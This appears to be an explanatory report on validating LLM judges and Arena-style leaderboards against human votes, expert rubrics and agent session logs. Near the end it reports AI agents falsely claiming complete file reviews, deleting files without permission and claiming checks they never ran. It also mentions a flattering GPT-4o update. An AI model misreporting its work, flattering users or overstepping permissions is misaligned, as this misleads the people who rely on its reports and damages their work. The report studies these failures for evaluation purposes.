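PPI measures the judge's errors on one model's responses, so each new model needs its own labels. At 240 labels per model, a leaderboard of 20 models needs 4,800. The sensitivity and specificity correction could need fewer labels by applying the same two rates to every model, but this works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them.

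Suppose users prefer Model U to the anchor half the time, but U's polished formatting lowers the judge's specificity from 0.7 to 0.6. The judge then gives U a win rate of 65%. Correcting this with the rates measured on T gives (0.65 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 58%, so U appears 8 points better than T even though users like them equally.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger error in real data. Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered biology questions correctly. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate.

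| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing one calibration set made the raw error much worse. PPI++ gave the correct direction but exaggerated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and a confidence interval for the difference between models. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a calibration set. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. The interval for mathematics questions included zero, yet sharing labels still turned a near-tie into an apparent 9-point deficit for Gemma.

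Collecting a few labels for each new model can show whether an existing correction still works. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on 4,961 Arena prompts with five systems, one of them deliberately unhelpful. They used one system's responses to learn how to convert the judge's scores into reference scores, then checked whether the average error was still zero on the others. The correction passed this check for the three other ordinary systems and failed it for the unhelpful one. When a correction fails, they advise collecting new labels or not reporting a score.

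GPT-5 supplied the reference scores in this test, so the results don't show how well the check works with human votes. A small check also misses moderate changes. With 30 labels and the judge from the 1,000-comparison example, the average error has a margin of about 16 points.

If a new model has no human votes, benchmark makers need stronger assumptions. In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use past human votes and judge verdicts to learn how strongly each judge responds to differences that people care about, and how features such as length and formatting affect its verdicts. They then estimate the new model's place on the human preference scale from the judges' verdicts alone. On Chatbot Arena data, their estimates had smaller errors than those of competing methods.

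This works only if the judges treat the new model's responses as they treated similar responses in the past. If a judge favors the new model's responses for a trait that the recorded features don't capture, the estimate will be wrong. Even if the assumption holds, the new model's score can't be more certain than the human scores of the older models it is compared with, however many verdicts the judges give.

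## Deciding whether human preference is the right standard

Agreement figures and statistical corrections both assume that human votes are correct. If most voters prefer a response with a hidden mistake, a judge that catches the mistake gets a lower agreement score, and a method like prediction-powered inference (PPI) moves the score toward the voters' error. Before checking a judge against votes, benchmark makers should therefore decide whether votes measure what they want to know.

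### The case for votes

The best argument for votes is that the voter knows what the request was for. When a tenant asks for an email to get a deposit back, only the tenant knows the landlord well enough to tell whether a warm or a firm one is more likely to work. An expert or an LLM judge has to guess this from a few lines of text. Voting also doesn't require anyone to define a good response in advance, so it can reward qualities that no checklist mentions.

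People who vote on a public site also write new instructions every day, which makes the test hard to memorize. Singh and colleagues, who wrote the most detailed criticism of Arena, accept that such a test can in principle keep up with what models can do.

The arguments for using human preference as the standard only work if voters can tell which response serves them better, and people often ask legal questions because they don't know the answer. The arguments are also weaker for visitors who type a puzzle just to test the models, because these visitors have no use for the response.

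### Errors that voters miss

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, argue that crowds are a poor guide to correctness on hard tasks because people in a hurry may pick the response that is longer or sounds more plausible. They propose an order of priorities: a response should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then suit people's taste in style. Their benchmark tests whether judges can apply the second priority. They built it in four steps:

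1. Take difficult questions with known answers from existing tests, including college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests.
2. Have GPT-4o answer each question several times, and check the answers automatically.
3. Drop the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong.
4. Pair a correct response with an incorrect one for each remaining question.

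This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so they have a similar style and the judge can't favour one developer's writing. However, the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself to judge.

The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts or two ties count as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once per pair and kept that answer would score 50%. In 2024 many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing. Those scores don't show how well the judges of late 2026 perform, but the method is still useful because it works on any set of questions with checkable answers. A benchmark maker can use it to build new pairs from a current model's mistakes and test the judge on those.

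JudgeBench tests judges, though, so it can't show how often voters get such pairs wrong. Arena has more direct evidence on voters. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Software extracts the claims in each response that someone could verify on the web, and AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The response with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. Arena then fits a single set of model strengths to both kinds of result by minimizing

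$$L = 0.75\,L_{\text{votes}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

where each *L* measures how badly the strengths fit that kind of result. (The software also adds a small penalty that keeps the strengths from becoming extreme.)

Arena checked over 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons. Responses averaged five checkable claims, 87% of them true, or about two false claims in every three responses. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between human preference and factual accuracy. As Arena gave factual accuracy more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily.

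The weak correlation could mean that voters overlook errors, or that they notice a wrong date and still prefer that response because it is more useful. Either way, a benchmark that matches the votes closely will reveal little about accuracy. The factual score treats a response with no checkable claims as equal to one whose claims are true on average, so a model could score well by avoiding facts, which is why Arena keeps most of the weight on votes. Averaging also lets several safe statements dilute one serious falsehood.

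### Style, flattery and the Llama 4 entry

Voters also respond to formatting and tone. Arena argues that rewarding style isn't wrong in itself, because a chatbot has to communicate well, but that the danger is that a polished response can hide errors. Style control doesn't correct for charm or flattery.

Meta's Llama 4 is an example of how a developer can exploit this. In April 2025, Meta's entry on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked above GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it was not the model Meta had released to the public. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear it had customized the entry "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons to show what voters had preferred, added the public version to the site and promised to change its policies.

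The episode also matters to anyone checking a judge. If a benchmark's makers had tested the public version of Llama 4 Maverick and compared its score with the experimental version's Arena score, they might have blamed the judge for a mismatch between two different models.

Flattery also caused trouble outside Arena in the same month, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too agreeable. The company later explained that the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users in early tests had seemed to like it. Those ratings have the same weakness as Arena votes, because people judge a single response right after reading it, before they know whether the advice was any good.

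Neither case shows how many ordinary votes go to the more flattering response. To find out, a benchmark maker could take existing responses, add only a compliment on the user's question to each, and have people compare the versions with and without it. If people prefer the complimentary versions clearly more than half the time, flattery probably helps the original responses win votes too.

### Private testing and unequal access

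In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues argue that Arena's rules favoured large companies. They examined about two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers, made between January 2024 and April 2025. Their main complaint is that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the best result. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google on the main site, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard.

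Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. With 3,000 votes per version, evenly matched opponents and no ties, the random error in an Arena score has a standard deviation of about 6 points. The expected gain from luck alone is then:

| Identical versions tested | Expected gain from picking the best |
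|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points |
| 10 | 10 points |
| 27 | 13 points |
| 50 | 14 points |

In its reply, Arena gave a similar figure, about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and called such boosts minimal. They are small compared with the range of scores across the whole leaderboard, but only 15 points separated first and tenth place in September 2026.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation in which the versions differed in quality. They give the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much variation in quality the researchers assumed. The criticism is fair, because the first figure requires more than twice as much variation as the second.

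The researchers also tested this in practice by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from their own company, Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company allowed to publish only the higher score can still benefit from noise, which was the researchers' complaint. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how much voters liked them.

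Arena's better reply is that luck fades as new votes come in. Suppose a lucky version starts with 13 undeserved points from 3,000 votes. If those votes still count, about 8 of the points remain after 2,000 new votes and only about 1 after 27,000. Real differences between versions don't fade, and Arena thinks it's good that the site helps developers find their best model. The disagreement is partly about what "best" means. A company that tests 27 versions can find the one Arena's voters like most, which need not be the most accurate or the most useful at work. A competitor that tests only one has no other versions to choose from.

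The second complaint concerns who receives Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4% went to companies with closed models, 29.7% to 83 models with downloadable weights, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons by its own count, which is close to the researchers' combined figure of 38.6% for the two kinds of open model. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors better responses.

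In its reply, Arena also rejects the claim that training on Arena data improves performance on Arena by 112%. The experiment behind that figure used Arena-Hard with an LLM judge and no human votes. Arena is right that this doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site. But the objection doesn't dispute the gain on Arena-Hard, which remains a concern for people who use that benchmark.

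Finally, the researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had, without an announcement, practically stopped appearing in comparisons, while Arena listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open models. This affects the scores as well as fairness. A model that stopped appearing in 2024 keeps a score based on the requests and opponents it had then, and removing models can break the chain of comparisons that the Bradley-Terry model needs to connect them all.

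Arena has since changed several rules:

- All providers may test multiple versions before release, subject to the system's capacity, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Arena maintains that this was always allowed.
- Since 15 June 2025, a public list has recorded models that no longer take part in comparisons.
- If a provider tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena promised to mark the score as "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* includes a rule of this kind.
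- The leaderboard lists only models that are generally available to the public, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which also notes that a changelog has recorded every change of method since July 2025.

The rules above leave out some of what Singh and colleagues had asked for, including a strict limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Anyone using Arena as a human reference can reduce the problem by excluding models with few votes since their release and confirming that the version on Arena is the one they are testing.

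### How two votes changed first place

A ranking can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order. In one set of Arena votes, removing two, or 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview.

GPT-4-0125-preview unexpectedly lost both of the removed votes. One visitor asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and preferred the response from Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. The other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred the response from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a small model.

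Such votes matter so much because, in the Bradley-Terry model, a vote affects a model's estimated strength in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the expected one. If a model should beat a weak opponent 90% of the time, a win counts +0.1 and a loss −0.9, so it takes nine wins to offset one loss. Against an equal opponent, a win counts +0.5 and a loss −0.5. A careless vote in a lopsided comparison can therefore affect the estimate more than a considered vote in a close one.

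The researchers found these two votes by searching for the most influential ones, and removing two at random would almost never have had this effect. The two models were also successive previews of GPT-4 Turbo and practically tied, so either could plausibly have ranked first. But a few dishonest votes could decide such a tie just as easily.

### When groups of users want different things

Arena's voters are people who chose to visit the site, so collecting more votes makes the ranking more precise without making the voters more representative. Arena also combines their votes into one strength score per model, even if different groups of visitors want different things.

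Suppose 60% of voters are programmers, who prefer Model T to Model U 65% of the time, and the other 40% are writers, who prefer T only 40% of the time. T ranks first with 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 40, or 55%, of all votes, a figure that describes neither group. If the shares were reversed, the two models would tie at 50%. The mix of voters therefore affects the ranking, just as the mix of tasks does.

If programmers cast most of the votes, a judge checked only against the pooled votes may reflect programmers' preferences. Separate scores for each category don't solve this if two groups want different responses to the same request, such as a short email and a thorough one. Benchmark makers then have to ask voters about their occupation or how they use chatbots, for example, and report how often the judge agrees with each group. When the groups disagree strongly, separate scores are less misleading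 than an average.

### Choosing another standard

Human votes are the natural standard for a benchmark meant to predict which chatbot people will like. If a benchmark has another purpose, its makers should check the LLM judge against something else.

| What the score should show | Standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| which response users will like | votes by users | users miss errors |
| whether answers to closed questions are correct | an answer key or a test program | few real requests have one answer |
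| whether a response's claims are true | fact-checking | true claims can be useless |
| whether advice in a specialist field is safe and complete | rubrics written by experts | experts may leave something out |
| whether work meets a profession's standards | blind comparison by professionals | slow and expensive |
| whether an agent did the job | records of its actions, with users' feedback | users may approve unfinished work |

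HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses expert rubrics. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria for what a response should include or avoid. A group of 262 physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model, GPT-4.1 in the original version, decides whether the response meets each one. Every criterion carries positive or negative points, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. For example, suppose a response could earn up to 20 points, and it earns 7 for telling the user to seek emergency care and 5 for asking about symptoms, but loses 6 for recommending an unsafe dose. Its score is (7 + 5 − 6) / 20, or 30%.

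HealthBench's criteria come from physicians and directly determine the score, unlike WildBench's checklists, which models drafted and people reviewed. A patient might well vote for a response with an unsafe dose because it sounds more helpful. OpenAI found that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But many of the conversations are synthetic, so HealthBench is somewhat less realistic than a chatbot log. Rubrics like these make sense where mistakes are serious and experts broadly agree on what a good response contains, but they are harder to write for requests such as a poem.

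GDPval, released by OpenAI in September 2025, keeps the pairwise format but uses professionals as the voters. Its tasks come from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and ask for the kind of product they deliver at work, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide presentation. Others in the same occupation compare the model's product with one made by a person, without knowing which is which. OpenAI also built an automated grader for the 220 tasks it published. The grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

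Expert comparison ensures that the voters can recognize a badly drafted contract, but even professionals disagree fairly often, so each item still needs several votes. This standard suits a company deciding whether a model can take over part of a job. It costs too much to use on every new version, so the company could use an automated grader for routine checks and bring back the professionals when a decision depends on the result.

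### Measuring agents by what happened

Comparing two responses side by side is impractical when each takes an hour of work and changes dozens of files. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that replaces pairwise votes with evidence from single sessions. It assigns a model to each session at random and compares the average outcomes. If users approve 70% of Model T's tasks, and the average across all models is 62%, T's effect is +8 points. Random assignment matters because people who can choose a model may save their hardest jobs for the strongest one, which would lower its approval rate.

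The first version combined five signals:

- confirmed success: whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove"
- praise and complaints: whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- steerability: whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it
- bash recovery: how many further commands the agent needed after its own command had failed (bash is a program for running typed commands)
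- tool hallucination: whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

Arena has already revised its list of automatic signals. It now counts failures per bash command, so a session without failures helps the model. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) record that Arena retired the tool hallucination signal on 18 November. Automatic signals need as much checking as a judge's prompt, since a plausible definition can reward the wrong thing.

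The choice of signal can also change the winner. On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. These were its top three:

| Model, at its highest setting | Overall index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |

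Fable 5.2 led the overall index by 107 points, but Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher on task completion at a quarter of the cost. The three task completion scores are close enough that they may be tied, so most of Fable's lead must come from the other signals, which are praise, steerability and bash reliability. Someone who only needs finished code might reasonably choose Sonnet.

Several of these signals still depend on the user's opinion, and a user who approves a task may not know what the agent skipped. Arena calls presenting incomplete work as complete "bluffing" and describes it as less common than openly leaving part of a task undone. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) found it very common in file review. Twelve models had to review sets of files, and the study compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. Agents left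 at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap, so about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report.

These false claims of a complete review hid real failures, because the agents that made them missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. Skipping work is probably easier in file review than in most tasks, so the 55% shouldn't be applied to agents in general. But Arena found the same problem in ordinary use when it introduced its Alignment Index in October 2026. Across 90,000 sessions with 27 models, even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

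People and LLM judges who read only the final report will tend to prefer the agent that claims to have checked everything, and they may agree perfectly because both were misled by the same false claim. Benchmark makers should therefore, for agent tasks, compare each claim of completion with the log of what the agent did, and count a false claim as a failure even if the user was satisfied.
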